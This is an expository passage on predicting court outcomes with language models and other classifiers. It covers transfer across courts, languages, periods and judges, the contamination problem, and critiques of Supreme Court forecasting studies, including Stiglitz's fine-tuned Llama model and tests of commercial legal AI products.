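Briefs and complaints give each side's version of the facts, and the court may accept neither. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the forecast into two steps. A language model first reads the plaintiff's claims and the list of evidence, and predicts which facts the court will find. It then uses the predicted facts, the claims and the evidence to predict whether the court will grant each claim fully, partly or not at all.

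In one of the 657 Chinese civil cases, a landlord demanded 142,082 yuan from a company that had rented space for a restaurant. The tenant submitted a closure application and chat messages to show that it had left on 31 May 2023. The landlord said the tenant had not left by 7 July. The court accepted the landlord's account on this point, so the tenant owed rent for June, but the court awarded only 35,752 yuan. A model that gets the move-out date wrong will probably also get the rent owed wrong.

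Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of input. The table gives the average accuracy of four general-purpose language models.

| Input, besides the claims | All cases | Defendant submitted evidence | Defendant submitted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 46.7% | 43.6% | 51.6% |
| Evidence and predicted facts | 48.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| Facts found by the court | 50.5% | 45.9% | 57.5% |

The courts granted 39% of the claims in full, so a model that always predicted this outcome would be right 39% of the time. Predicting the facts first closed more than a third of the gap between predictions from the evidence and predictions from the facts the court found, but that was only 1.4 percentage points. Most of the gain came from cases in which the defendant had submitted no evidence. When both sides had submitted evidence, which is when the facts are hardest to find, the extra step added about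 half a percentage point.

The court's own facts improved accuracy by less than four points over the evidence alone, a much smaller gap than in the European experiment. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues used ready-made language models without training them on labelled judgments, so the models had less chance to learn how these courts describe winners and losers. Another is that the evidence lists also came from finished judgments, and a judge may leave out or shorten evidence that turned out not to matter. Even the predictions from evidence alone are therefore not quite forecasts.

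The models' predictions also depended on the order of the evidence. Plaintiffs lost 17% of the cases in which both sides had submitted evidence. Claude 3.5 predicted that the plaintiff would lose in 18% of these cases when the defendant's evidence came last, but in only 2% when the plaintiff's came last.

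## Moving a model to another court, period or language

Researchers tested nearly all the models described so far on cases from the same court that supplied the training cases. Someone who wants to use a model in another court or on next year's cases also needs to know how well it transfers, meaning how well it performs on a court, period, legal area or language other than the one it was trained on.

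### What can change

A model can lose accuracy in a new setting because the law, the mix of cases, the judges or the style of the judgments differs. A move to another court, period or language each changes a different combination of these.

| Move to another | Law | Mix of cases | Judges | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's court | Different | Different | Different | Different format, often another language |
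| Period | Amended or reinterpreted | New kinds of dispute | Gradually replaced | Changes with habits and reforms |
| Legal area | Different rules | Different | Often another division of the court | Similar format, different vocabulary |
| Language, same court | Mostly the same | May differ | May differ | Different |

A change in the law can make a model useless immediately, as *Gideon* did to the right-to-counsel formulas. A different mix of cases is harder to notice. Suppose a model built on a court where half of all appeals succeed gives one appeal a 70% chance. In a court where only 20% succeed, the ratio of successes to failures is 1:4 instead of 1:1. If nothing else differs, the odds for this appeal fall from 7:3 to 7:12, which is a 37% chance. The model would still rank the appeals correctly, but it would be badly calibrated.

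Joint training adds cases from elsewhere to a model's local training cases, and it often helps a little. Zero-shot transfer, which applies a model to a court or language from which it has had no labelled cases, usually fails. A good result from joint training is therefore no reason to use a foreign model without training it on local cases.

### Three languages in one court

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court is a convenient place to study language, because it decides appeals in German, French and Italian under largely the same law. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis used XLM-R, a transformer pre-trained on ordinary text in many languages. They had about 35,000 training cases in German, 21,000 in French and 3,000 in Italian, all older than the test cases. They also had a program translate every training case into the other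 two languages, which tripled the number of documents. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Training cases | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language only | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.659 |
| All three languages | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.689 |
| All three, plus translations | 0.702 | 0.715 | 0.721 |
| The other two languages only | 0.584 | 0.587 | 0.681 |

Always predicting "dismissed" would score about 0.45. Joint training improved the score in every language, especially Italian, which had the fewest cases. When the training data included no cases in the test language, the German and French scores fell by about ten points. The Italian score rose, so training on 57,000 German and French cases worked better than training on 3,000 Italian ones.

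Niklaus and colleagues attribute the German result to vocabulary, since French and Italian are Romance languages and German isn't. But performance fell as much on French as on German. The model tested on French had only 3,000 Italian cases to learn from, whereas the one tested on Italian had 21,000 French cases, so a related language probably helps only if it supplies enough cases.

### Regions and legal areas

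The Swiss appeals come from eight regions, one of which, "Federation", covers cases from federal bodies. In six of the eight, a model trained on some other region's appeals beat the region's own model, usually by two points or less. In every region, a model trained on appeals from all eight beat all the models trained on just one. This suggests that the number of training cases matters more than their origin, but it doesn't show that a model trained on one court's decisions can predict another's, because the same federal court decided all of these appeals.

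Legal area made a much larger difference:

| Trained on | Tested on public law | Civil law | Criminal law | Social law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public law | 0.564 | 0.522 | 0.597 | 0.601 |
| Civil law | 0.444 | 0.642 | 0.455 | 0.436 |
| Criminal law | 0.408 | 0.558 | 0.845 | 0.611 |
| Social law | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| All four | 0.580 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.702 |

The public-law model scores 0.597 on criminal cases, while a model trained on criminal cases scores 0.845. The public-law model's score is higher than the 0.564 it gets on public-law cases, but it is still poor because criminal cases are easy to predict. A transferred model's score is therefore more usefully compared with that of a model trained on local cases, in the same column, than with its own score on the type of case it was trained on.

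### Articles absent from training

A new law has no decided cases for a model to learn from. A judge can still read the text and apply it, and *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification* (Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair, 2023) tested whether a model can do the same. The study used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and ten articles of the Convention. Its model receives the facts of a case and the text of one article, and predicts whether the state violated that article.

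This helped somewhat with articles the model had seen in training. Its macro-F1 on violations was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a similar model that received only the facts. The researchers then divided the articles into two groups of five, trained the model on one group and tested it on the other, in both directions.

They also tried two methods of adaptation. One reuses the training method meant to remove layout clues from European cases, but applies it to clues about which article is involved, in the hope that the network will rely on what the articles have in common. The other reduces the average difference between the numbers for different articles.

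| Method | Macro-F1, articles in training | Macro-F1, unseen articles |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.64–0.68 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Adaptation without the text of the unseen articles | 0.62–0.67 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Adaptation with their text, but no outcomes | 0.60–0.68 | 0.10–0.15 |

These scores count only the violations the model finds, so 0.03 means it found almost none. If states violate an article in 10% of cases, answering "violation" every time gives an F1 of 0.18. Even the adapted models may therefore be no better than always giving the same answer.

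Transfer worked better between related rights. Santosh and colleagues tested models on the right to property, which a later protocol added to the Convention. After adaptation with the text of that article, models trained on cases about fair trials and private life scored a micro-F1 of 0.74 to 0.75. Models trained on cases about torture, liberty and the right to life scored 0.50 to 0.66. (These figures seem to also count correct "no violation" answers, so they aren't comparable with the table.) A legal expert chose the related articles in advance, but this was the only test, and it covered one article.

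### Later years

The models of the European Court that researchers tested on later years in 2020 lost eight to ten points compared with tests on mixed years. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, ran a much larger test on 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions. He divided them into three periods: before the war, from the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and from the full-scale invasion in 2022. XLM-R had to predict from the facts section whether the court granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. The macro-F1 scores were:

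| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | 2014–2021 | 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.469 |
| 2014–2021 | 0.692 | 0.641 | 0.484 |
| 2022–2026 | 0.693 | 0.656 | 0.603 |

Ovcharov measures the loss from using old training cases by the fall in the first row, from 0.672 to 0.469, or 20 points. This overstates the loss, because the wartime cases were harder for every model. Even the model trained on wartime cases reached only 0.603, so the old training cases account for only the 13 points between 0.469 and 0.603. For a larger version of XLM-R, the corresponding figures are 27 and 18 points.

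The model trained on wartime cases did slightly better on the oldest cases than the model trained on cases from that earlier period. Ovcharov suggests that legal language accumulates, since new statutes add to the old ones and seldom replace them entirely. That may be right, but a forecaster has to predict cases that come after the training data.

Retraining is the obvious remedy. When Ovcharov trained the larger model on the three periods in date order, its score on the wartime cases rose to about 0.61. Training on the wartime cases alone had already given 0.59, so the older cases added little. When the order was reversed, with the oldest cases last, the score was 0.50. These results come from only one or two runs each, but they suggest that anyone updating a model should train it on the newest cases last.

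Changes in how courts write may explain some of the decline. A simple word-count classifier scored between 0.69 and 0.87 when tested on the period it was trained on, well above XLM-R. Ovcharov says the classifier may have picked up phrases that state the outcome. If the networks also used such phrases, a new drafting style could lower their scores without any change in the law. A war is also an extreme case, and the decline may be slower in a country with stable courts.

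### Another country

To see whether foreign cases help, Niklaus and colleagues translated about 30,000 judgments of the Supreme Court of India into the three Swiss languages.

| Training cases | German | French | Italian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, with translations | 0.702 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Swiss and Indian | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.720 |
| Indian only | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.495 | 0.493 |

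Adding the Indian cases to the training data raised the average score by less than a point. A model trained without any Swiss cases was only slightly better than always answering "dismissed". The researchers had no legal explanation for the gain and thought it came mostly from having more cases. They could have checked this by shuffling the outcomes of the Indian cases before adding them, since an equal gain would have meant that the model learned nothing from how Indian judges decide.

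Ovcharov tested transfer between Ukraine and Switzerland in both directions. A model trained on Ukrainian cases from 2014 to 2021 scored 0.779 on Ukrainian cases, where it only had to distinguish full success from dismissal, and 0.454 on Swiss cases, about the same as always predicting "dismissed". Transfer from Switzerland to Ukraine also failed, but this is weak evidence because the Swiss-trained model scored only 0.494 on Swiss cases and so had little to transfer.

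Training on Swiss cases and then Ukrainian ones raised the scores by 3 to 10 points. The scores still declined over time by about as much, and Ovcharov concludes that such drift doesn't depend on the jurisdiction. His data can't establish this, because he measured the decline only on Ukrainian cases.

In all these experiments the law, the language and the format of the judgments changed together, so it is unclear which change made the model fail. Moving a model between two countries that share a language, such as Germany and German-speaking Switzerland, would help to separate these causes, but no published study appears to have done this. Models that forecast from documents written before the decision also seem not to have been tested across countries.

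*CrossLex* (2026) tests the legal reasoning of language models by giving them the same invented facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. The best models compared the three systems almost perfectly but often attached a legal conclusion to the wrong jurisdiction. The results don't show how well the models would predict real decisions in those places.

### Groups within one court

A model's average score can be misleading even in the court that supplied its training cases. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) reports macro-F1 separately for different groups of cases. In its Chinese task, models predicted which of six ranges the prison term fell into.

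| Court and grouping | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| European Court, accused state | Central and Eastern Europe, 0.702 | Other states, 0.487 |
| European Court, applicant's age | Middle group, 0.597 | 35 or under, 0.462 |
| European Court, applicant's gender | Women, 0.606 | Men, 0.544 |
| Switzerland, language | French, 0.706 | Italian, 0.652 |
| Switzerland, legal area | Criminal law, 0.834 | Public law, 0.569 |
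| Switzerland, region | Eastern Switzerland, 0.736 | Federation, 0.639 |
| China, region | Beijing, 0.668 | Sichuan, 0.564 |
| China, defendant's gender | Men, 0.603 | Women, 0.601 |

The number of training cases explains only some of these gaps. Central and Eastern European states accounted for 80% of the European training cases, and the model did best on cases from those states. But in the Swiss data, public law had more training cases than any other area of law and the lowest score.

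The mix of outcomes probably affects a group's score too. The outcome that the European model predicted worst made up 57% of the test cases against the other states, but only 7% of those against Central and Eastern European states. A low score for a group therefore doesn't prove that the model treats similar cases differently. But the overall score is too optimistic for a lawyer with a complaint against France.

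Chalkidis and colleagues also tried several training methods to narrow such gaps. One gives more weight to whichever group the model is currently getting wrong. It raised the lowest score among the Swiss languages from 0.650 to 0.699, but among legal areas it reduced the lowest score from 0.569 to 0.526 and the average from 0.694 to 0.575. No method worked consistently across the courts and groups.

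### One judge's model on another judge's cases

Changing the judge may matter even when the court and the law stay the same. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied French appeals about where children should live after their parents separate. The law lists factors to consider but doesn't rank them, so judges have a lot of discretion. The data were 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. Judges placed the child with the mother in 67% of the rulings and with the father in 22%, and split the child's residence between them in 10%.

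A language model, Llama 3.3, read the judgments and filled in 31 coded facts, such as each parent's request, the child's preference and whether a parent lived near the school. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of thirteen presiding judges with more than 300 rulings. He trained a general model on rulings by the remaining judges, who had 11,975 between them, and tested every model on every judge's cases. Always answering "mother" would score a macro-F1 of about 0.27. Averaged over the thirteen judges, his random forests scored:

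| Model applied to a judge's cases | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 0.846 |
| The general model | 0.792 |
| Another judge's model | 0.785 |

With random forests, each judge's own model scored higher than the general model for all thirteen judges. With boosted trees and with support vector machines, this was true for nine of the thirteen. The highest score for any judge was 0.93, on 63 rulings.

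The average scores suggest that most of what the models learned from one judge's rulings also applies to other judges, although Zambrano concludes that they capture individual patterns that are "not transferable to other judges". On average, a model trained on only a few hundred rulings by another judge scored within a point of the general model. One trained on a judge in Besançon scored 0.92 on the rulings of a judge in Saint-Denis, Réunion, whose own model scored 0.85. The models probably transfer well because they all relied heavily on the parents' requests and the child's preferences. Removing these facts lowered the general model's score from 0.79 to 0.61.

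Rulings on siblings may explain some of the advantage of a judge's own model. Each test set is almost exactly a fifth of the judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano divided the data by ruling rather than by case. One child's ruling could then be in the training set and a sibling's in the test set. Because siblings often have the same facts and the same outcome, this would help the judge's own model, but not the general model or the other judges' models, which had never seen the family. The judge's own model could therefore have an advantage even if all the judges decided alike.

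Keeping each family on one side of the split would remove this problem. Zambrano also doesn't report a temporal split. The thirteen judges sat in different cities and years, so some of what looks like a judge's personal style may be local practice.

### What to measure in a new court

A model's score in one court is a poor guide to how it will perform in another, so anyone who wants to use it there needs to test it on local cases, starting by calculating the local majority baseline. The imported model should beat both that baseline and a simple model trained on whatever local cases are available. Even a small local dataset can be useful, since a model trained on 3,000 Italian cases scored 0.66.

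The test also needs to use cases later than those in the training data, and only inputs that the user will have at the time of the forecast. If the model stays in use, someone has to repeat the test and recheck the calibration as new decisions arrive. In Ukraine, the model trained on cases from 2014 to 2021 scored 12 points lower on cases from the next period than a model trained on that later period.

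Measuring a model's accuracy separately for each legal area, language and type of party takes many test cases. If a model is right in 75% of 300 cases, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. With the same accuracy on 50 cases, the margin is about twelve points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 87%. A small court may need several years to produce enough decisions for such a test, and by then the oldest may no longer reflect how the court decides.

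## Language models as forecasters, 2023 to 2026

Nearly every method so far needed decided cases from the court in question, and small courts have few. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to avoid this problem. Their developers train them to continue text from much of the public internet, including statutes, judgments and legal commentary. A user can describe a dispute in ordinary English and ask who will win, without supplying any decided cases.

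*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of forecasting. Traditional machine learning works best when there is plenty of similar data and conditions are stable, as in weather forecasting. People can also forecast from a few data points and rules of thumb, and researchers have hoped that language models could do the same. Forecasting US Supreme Court decisions falls between the two, since the court has a long record of votes but heard fewer than sixty argued cases in a recent year.

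### Prompting, fine-tuning and agents

The simplest way to use a language model is prompting. The user writes instructions, adds documents such as the lawyers' briefs, and asks for a prediction. The model's weights stay the same, so a lawyer can try this on any court within minutes. But the answer may depend on how the user words the request, and predictions made with a stated confidence of 80% are not guaranteed to be right 80% of the time.

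Fine-tuning continues the model's training on decided cases. For each case, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual vote and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, as researchers had already done with BERT. Newer models have billions of weights, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of extra ones. This reduces the computing power needed, but fine-tuning again requires labelled cases.

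An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools. Some legal agents search for relevant law, read the results, and either search again or answer. Others play roles, with separate instructions for each judge. *Facts & Fictions* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tests both prompted models and agents in the role of Supreme Court justices. Each received the facts, the legal question and the oral argument so far, and had to produce what a particular justice would say next. The researchers scored the results on 20 measures of realism and of usefulness to a lawyer practising for a hearing. A model could score well on these measures and still predict votes poorly, since a justice may ask tough questions of both sides.

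### Contamination

A current language model given the briefs in *Gideon v. Wainwright* and asked for a prediction will almost certainly answer that the Court will overrule *Betts v. Brady*, which no formula of the time could have predicted. This is no evidence that the model can forecast, because its training data contain many accounts of the decision.

Contamination is the presence of a test case or its outcome in a language model's training data. It can occur even if the input is free of leakage, because the information is already in the model's weights. A temporal split doesn't prevent it either, because a researcher who fine-tunes a model on cases up to 2023 and tests it on cases from 2024 controls only the fine-tuning data, not the text on which the developer first trained the model.

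A clean test needs cases decided after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. If the model can search the internet, even this is not enough, because a search for commentary on a case may turn up the ruling. Telling the model to ignore the result doesn't help much, since nobody can check whether the result affected its forecast. The most convincing evidence is a forecast published before the court ruled.

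Such tests are slow. A researcher who wants to test a model on a full Supreme Court term has to wait nine months for fewer than sixty results, and by then the developer has probably released a better model.

Testing models on older cases is faster, but the results are harder to interpret. In *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, Stiglitz, Haim and colleagues (2026) prompted several models to predict the cases of the 2023 term. Depending on the model, they got 76% to 82% of the outcomes right, slightly less than the human crowd. That term ended in July 2024. A model with a later training cutoff could have seen reports of every decision, so a score counts as forecasting only if the model's cutoff was earlier.

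### Stiglitz's model of the Supreme Court

In April 2026 Stiglitz, of Cornell University, reported results for a language model he calls the Experience Model. He started from Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta lets anyone download, and fine-tuned it on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. Fine-tuning took three to four hours on a single processor. He tested the model on the 2024 term, which ran from October 2024 to the following summer. The training and test sets together contain about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes.

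The model had to make its prediction as soon as the oral argument ended. Stiglitz gave it no press commentary, no forecasts by other people and no information about how long the Court took to decide. It works in four steps:

1. Other language models read the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and turn them into a structured list of features. These include the issue, the consequences of adopting one legal rule over another, and how often each justice questioned each side.
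2. Llama receives this list and the name of one justice, and gives the probability that the justice will vote to reverse.
3. It repeats the prediction several times with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and averages the results.
4. A simulation combines the nine probabilities into a probability that the Court will reverse.

The last step is needed because justices often vote together. If each of nine justices has a 60% chance of voting to reverse and they vote independently, the chance of at least five votes to reverse is 73%. If all nine always vote the same way, it is only 60%. Stiglitz simulates each case 10,000 times with a method called a one-factor Gaussian copula. In its standard form, justice i votes to reverse in a given trial if:

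√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ < Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)

pᵢ is the justice's probability from step 3, and Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) is the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Z is a random number that all nine justices share in that trial, and eᵢ is a separate random number for each justice. ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the justices' votes are correlated, and Stiglitz estimated it from earlier cases. The probability of reversal is the share of the 10,000 trials in which a majority votes to reverse.

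Stiglitz also retrained two older models and tested them on the same term: the random forest of Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, and a simplified version of the classification trees from 2002.

| 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |
| Random forest | 68% | 75% |
| Random forest, only features known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
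| Classification trees | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

Neither of the older models beat a baseline of always answering "reverse" when predicting case outcomes at the time of oral argument. The new model did, with a macro-F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.42 for the baseline. The Court affirmed in 15 of the 56 cases. The model predicted nine affirmances, and seven of them were correct.

### Fifty-six cases

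The model predicted 46 of the 56 cases correctly (82%). Always answering "reverse" would have gotten 41 right, and FantasySCOTUS, the online prediction game, got about 43 (76%). The model's lead over the human crowd, which Stiglitz presents as a main result, is therefore three or four cases. With only 56 cases, the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

The model's lead over the crowd is even smaller in the part of the article where Stiglitz breaks down 54 of the cases by vote margin. The percentages there work out to 44 correct predictions for the model and 42 for the crowd. He also names five unanimous affirmances that the model got wrong, but the accuracy he gives for unanimous decisions allows only three errors.

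The crowd was clearly better on individual votes, with about 35 more correct out of 501, but the model did better on case outcomes. The same split occurred in 2002. Stiglitz partly credits the model's well-calibrated probabilities for its result on cases, but he doesn't report what it would have scored by counting its predicted votes. Luck is at least as likely an explanation with a sample of this size.

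The players could read commentary and wait until the day of the decision, while the model had to stop at the oral argument, so even a tie would have been a good result for the model. However, the 76% is for the players as a group. Josh Blackman, who founded the game, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. That figure is also flattering, because it covers only the people who turned out to be the best.

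The probabilities are a firmer result than the 82%, because there are nearly nine times as many votes as cases. The model's Brier score on votes was 0.17, about a quarter lower than the score of about 0.23 from giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal. Stiglitz says that his model nearly halves the error, but he compares it with giving every vote a 100% chance of reversal, which scores 0.35 and is more certain than any sensible forecaster would be. On cases, the model scored 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a constant forecast of 73%.

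Stiglitz also measured calibration directly. He sorted the votes into ten groups by predicted probability, compared the average prediction in each group with the actual share of votes to reverse, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points, which is fairly good, though predicting 65% for every vote would have produced almost no gap.

### What oral argument contributed

To measure how much the oral argument helped, Stiglitz ran an ablation, training a second version of the model without it. Without the justices' questions, the model mostly predicted reversal, the more common outcome. It predicted 40 cases correctly, down from 46 and one fewer than always answering "reverse" would have, and recognised three affirmances instead of seven.

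Kaufman and colleagues had similarly found that, for earlier terms, facts about the case alone didn't beat their baseline. In 2005 Chief Justice Roberts reported that the side that received more questions lost 86% of the time in a sample of 28 cases. The justices' questions may just reveal views they formed while reading the briefs, so these findings don't show that oral argument changes their minds.

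Adding oral argument raised accuracy by at least ten points for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Stiglitz suggests that some justices reveal their leanings more openly. Gorsuch's gain may instead reflect a low starting point, since the model without oral argument got only about 55% of his votes right. With about 55 votes per justice, ten points is only five or six votes, so the exact order of the justices means little.

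### Could the model have known the results?

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the test term opened, so its original training data can't contain the rulings. The weak point is the first step, in which the features were prepared by other language models that Stiglitz identifies only as "frontier LLMs". If their training data included reports of the 2024 term, their summaries of what was at stake could have favoured the winning side, much as a court's own summary of the facts does.

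The ablation partly checks for this. The version without oral argument still used the features that these models had extracted from the briefs and the lower court's decision. If those features had revealed the results, it should have got more than 71% of the cases right. The problem is harder to rule out for the features from the oral argument. Counting questions is mechanical, but deciding whether a question is hostile to one side takes judgement, and a language model that had seen the ruling might judge differently.

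Contamination could also have lowered the score. The models that extracted the features had probably been trained on the results of many of the older cases in Llama's training set. If hints of those results got into the training features but not the test features, Llama would have learned to rely on clues that were missing from the test set.

Stiglitz could settle the question by re-extracting the features with models whose training cutoffs fall before October 2024. His forecasts for the 2025 term, which he has posted on his website, Reasonable Machines, as the cases came up, are a better test.

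### Forecasts of the 2025 term

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case the Supreme Court heard and decided in its 2025 term. All four came out before the term opened in October 2025, so their original training data can't have included the decisions. The researchers found some of the predictions surprisingly accurate, but concluded that the usual measures made the models look better than they were.

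Much of the models' accuracy in predicting votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds.

A model can predict most votes correctly while misjudging which issue will decide the case. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse and the three liberals to affirm, but the Court reverses unanimously because the lower court made a procedural mistake. The model still gets the outcome and six of the nine votes right. This matters because unanimous decisions are common. In Stiglitz's breakdown of the 2024 term, 23 of 54 cases were unanimous and only nine were decided 6–3.

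The four models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the findings can't be taken as a limit on what a language model can do in late 2026. A stronger model might recognise more of the technical issues, but it still wouldn't have access to the justices' private discussions.

The Economist has been running a public experiment of its own. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) describes SCOTUSbot, which builds a "digital twin" of each justice from the justice's votes, speeches and writings and uses the twins to predict cases. On 28 May 2026 the newspaper published forecasts for three pending cases:

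- In *Trump v. Cook*, the president would lose 7–2 or 6–3 in his attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve.
- In *Trump v. Barbara*, he would lose 8–1 over his order to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States.
- In *Trump v. Slaughter*, he would win the power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

The first two forecasts put several conservative justices on the same side as the liberals, so SCOTUSbot was not just sorting the justices by party. But the forecasts may have added little to what a well-informed reader could expect, because The Economist's reporters had found the justices sceptical of the president's position at the oral arguments in both cases.

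The newspaper calls two earlier versions of the bot "reasonably accurate" but gives no score in the article. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete against the models on several of the term's most consequential cases. The comparison is fair because people and models forecast the same cases in advance. But a handful of headline cases can't show how well either would do on the rest of the term, and Stillwell and Harrington found that the models were most prone to predict an ideological split in headline cases.

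Justice Sonia Sotomayor told an audience at the University of Alabama that accurate AI predictions of Supreme Court rulings suggested the Court might not be open enough to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. Much of that accuracy requires no AI, however. The party asking the Supreme Court to overturn a decision has historically won at least 66% of the time, according to Legalytics, a newsletter that analyses court data.

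### Three legal products and one robbery

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The data led them to Okello Chatrie. He argued that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, and the Supreme Court heard his case in April 2026.

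National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) reports a test of three commercial products for lawyers: CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé. After the oral argument, the testers gave each product the same briefs, court records and transcript. They used a single prompt to instruct it to act as the justices, predict each vote with reasons, draft an opinion and state its confidence. They published the results on 17 June, twelve days before the ruling, because commentary on the decision would soon reach the databases these products search.

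All three products predicted that Chatrie would win. Two predicted a 5–4 vote, with Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch and Jackson in the majority. The third added Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett, for a 7–2 vote. The article doesn't identify which product gave which answer.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining the location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, because people reasonably expect such data to be private. The vote was 6–3 (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*), and Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants*). The products correctly predicted who would win on the main question, but none predicted six votes for Chatrie, so each must have got at least one justice wrong.

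The products' predictions differed from the decision of the court below, where 14 of the 15 judges had voted against Chatrie. But anyone who always predicts a win for the party that appealed to the Supreme Court would also have been right. The testers ran the prompt only once on each product, and a second run might have produced a different vote, so the gap between 5–4 and 7–2 may not reflect a real difference between the products.

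The predicted reasons are more informative than the predicted votes. All three products predicted that Justice Alito would rely at least partly on the good-faith exception, which lets courts admit evidence if the police reasonably trusted a faulty warrant. Two predicted the same of Justice Barrett. But the Court had agreed to decide only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, not whether the evidence could be admitted if they had. A lawyer preparing with these predictions would have spent time on an issue that the Court had set aside.

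Feeding a model the parties' briefs carries another risk. Researchers in Maynooth and Dublin found in 2026 that the quality of the arguments affects language models' verdicts. Good arguments should influence judges too, but a model that is more easily swayed than the judges will overrate the chances of the side with the better advocate.

### Chinese criminal cases

LegalEvolver, the November 2026 program that scored best on Chinese charges in the comparison with TopJudge and BERT, can be used to compare prompting, searching and fine-tuning on a single model. Yang and colleagues built it on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model with 8 billion weights. It can search collections of criminal law articles, precedents, official interpretations of the law, and sentencing guidelines.

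The researchers concentrated on the search queries. Suppose a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" is too vague, because the case turns on whether the owner meant to give up the phone or only to lend it for a moment. That is what separates fraud from theft, so a good query should mention it. The training works like this:

1. The model attempts each training case several times, with different searches. The researchers also rewrite some of its weaker queries and let it continue from there.
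2. They keep the attempts that ended with the correct article, charge and sentence, and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Another language model compares successful and failed attempts at the same case and turns the differences into criteria for a good query.
4. The model then practises on further cases. It gets a reward for correct answers, for using the required format and for queries that meet the criteria.
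5. After each round, the researchers update the criteria with the model's latest attempts and repeat the practice.

They tested the result on 1,000 single-defendant cases from CAIL2018 and 2,000 multi-defendant cases from another collection, CMDL. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | Charge, one defendant | Sentence, one defendant | Charge, several defendants | Sentence, several defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
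| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 56.9% | 8.7% | 73.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted, with search | 58.2% | 10.2% | 75.9% | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuned on successful attempts | 76.6% | 20.0% | 79.6% | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for correct answers and format | 78.2% | 21.2% | 82.1% | 24.0% |
| LegalEvolver | 79.4% | 22.1% | 84.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-Max, a larger model, prompted | 76.4% | 10.5% | 83.3% | 10.5% |
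| BERT | 76.4% | 19.2% | 79.3% | 20.8% |

On single-defendant cases, a search tool raised the prompted model's accuracy on charges by about one point, and fine-tuning on successful attempts added another 18. The special criteria for queries, the main new idea, added about one more. With 1,000 test cases, a difference that small could be due to chance, although LegalEvolver was also ahead on multi-defendant cases.

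The results for prison terms are the clearest evidence against relying on prompting alone. Qwen-Max was as good as BERT at naming the charge, but only about half as good at predicting the prison term. A likely reason is that a model needs decided cases to learn where in the statutory range Chinese courts usually set the term.

Contamination could come from two sources. CAIL2018 and its labels have been public since 2018, so Qwen's original training data may include its cases. LegalEvolver's precedent search also uses China Judgments Online, the official website that the CAIL2018 cases came from, and each result includes the charge and the prison term. Yang and colleagues don't mention removing the test cases from this collection. If a search returned the test case itself, the model could copy the answer.

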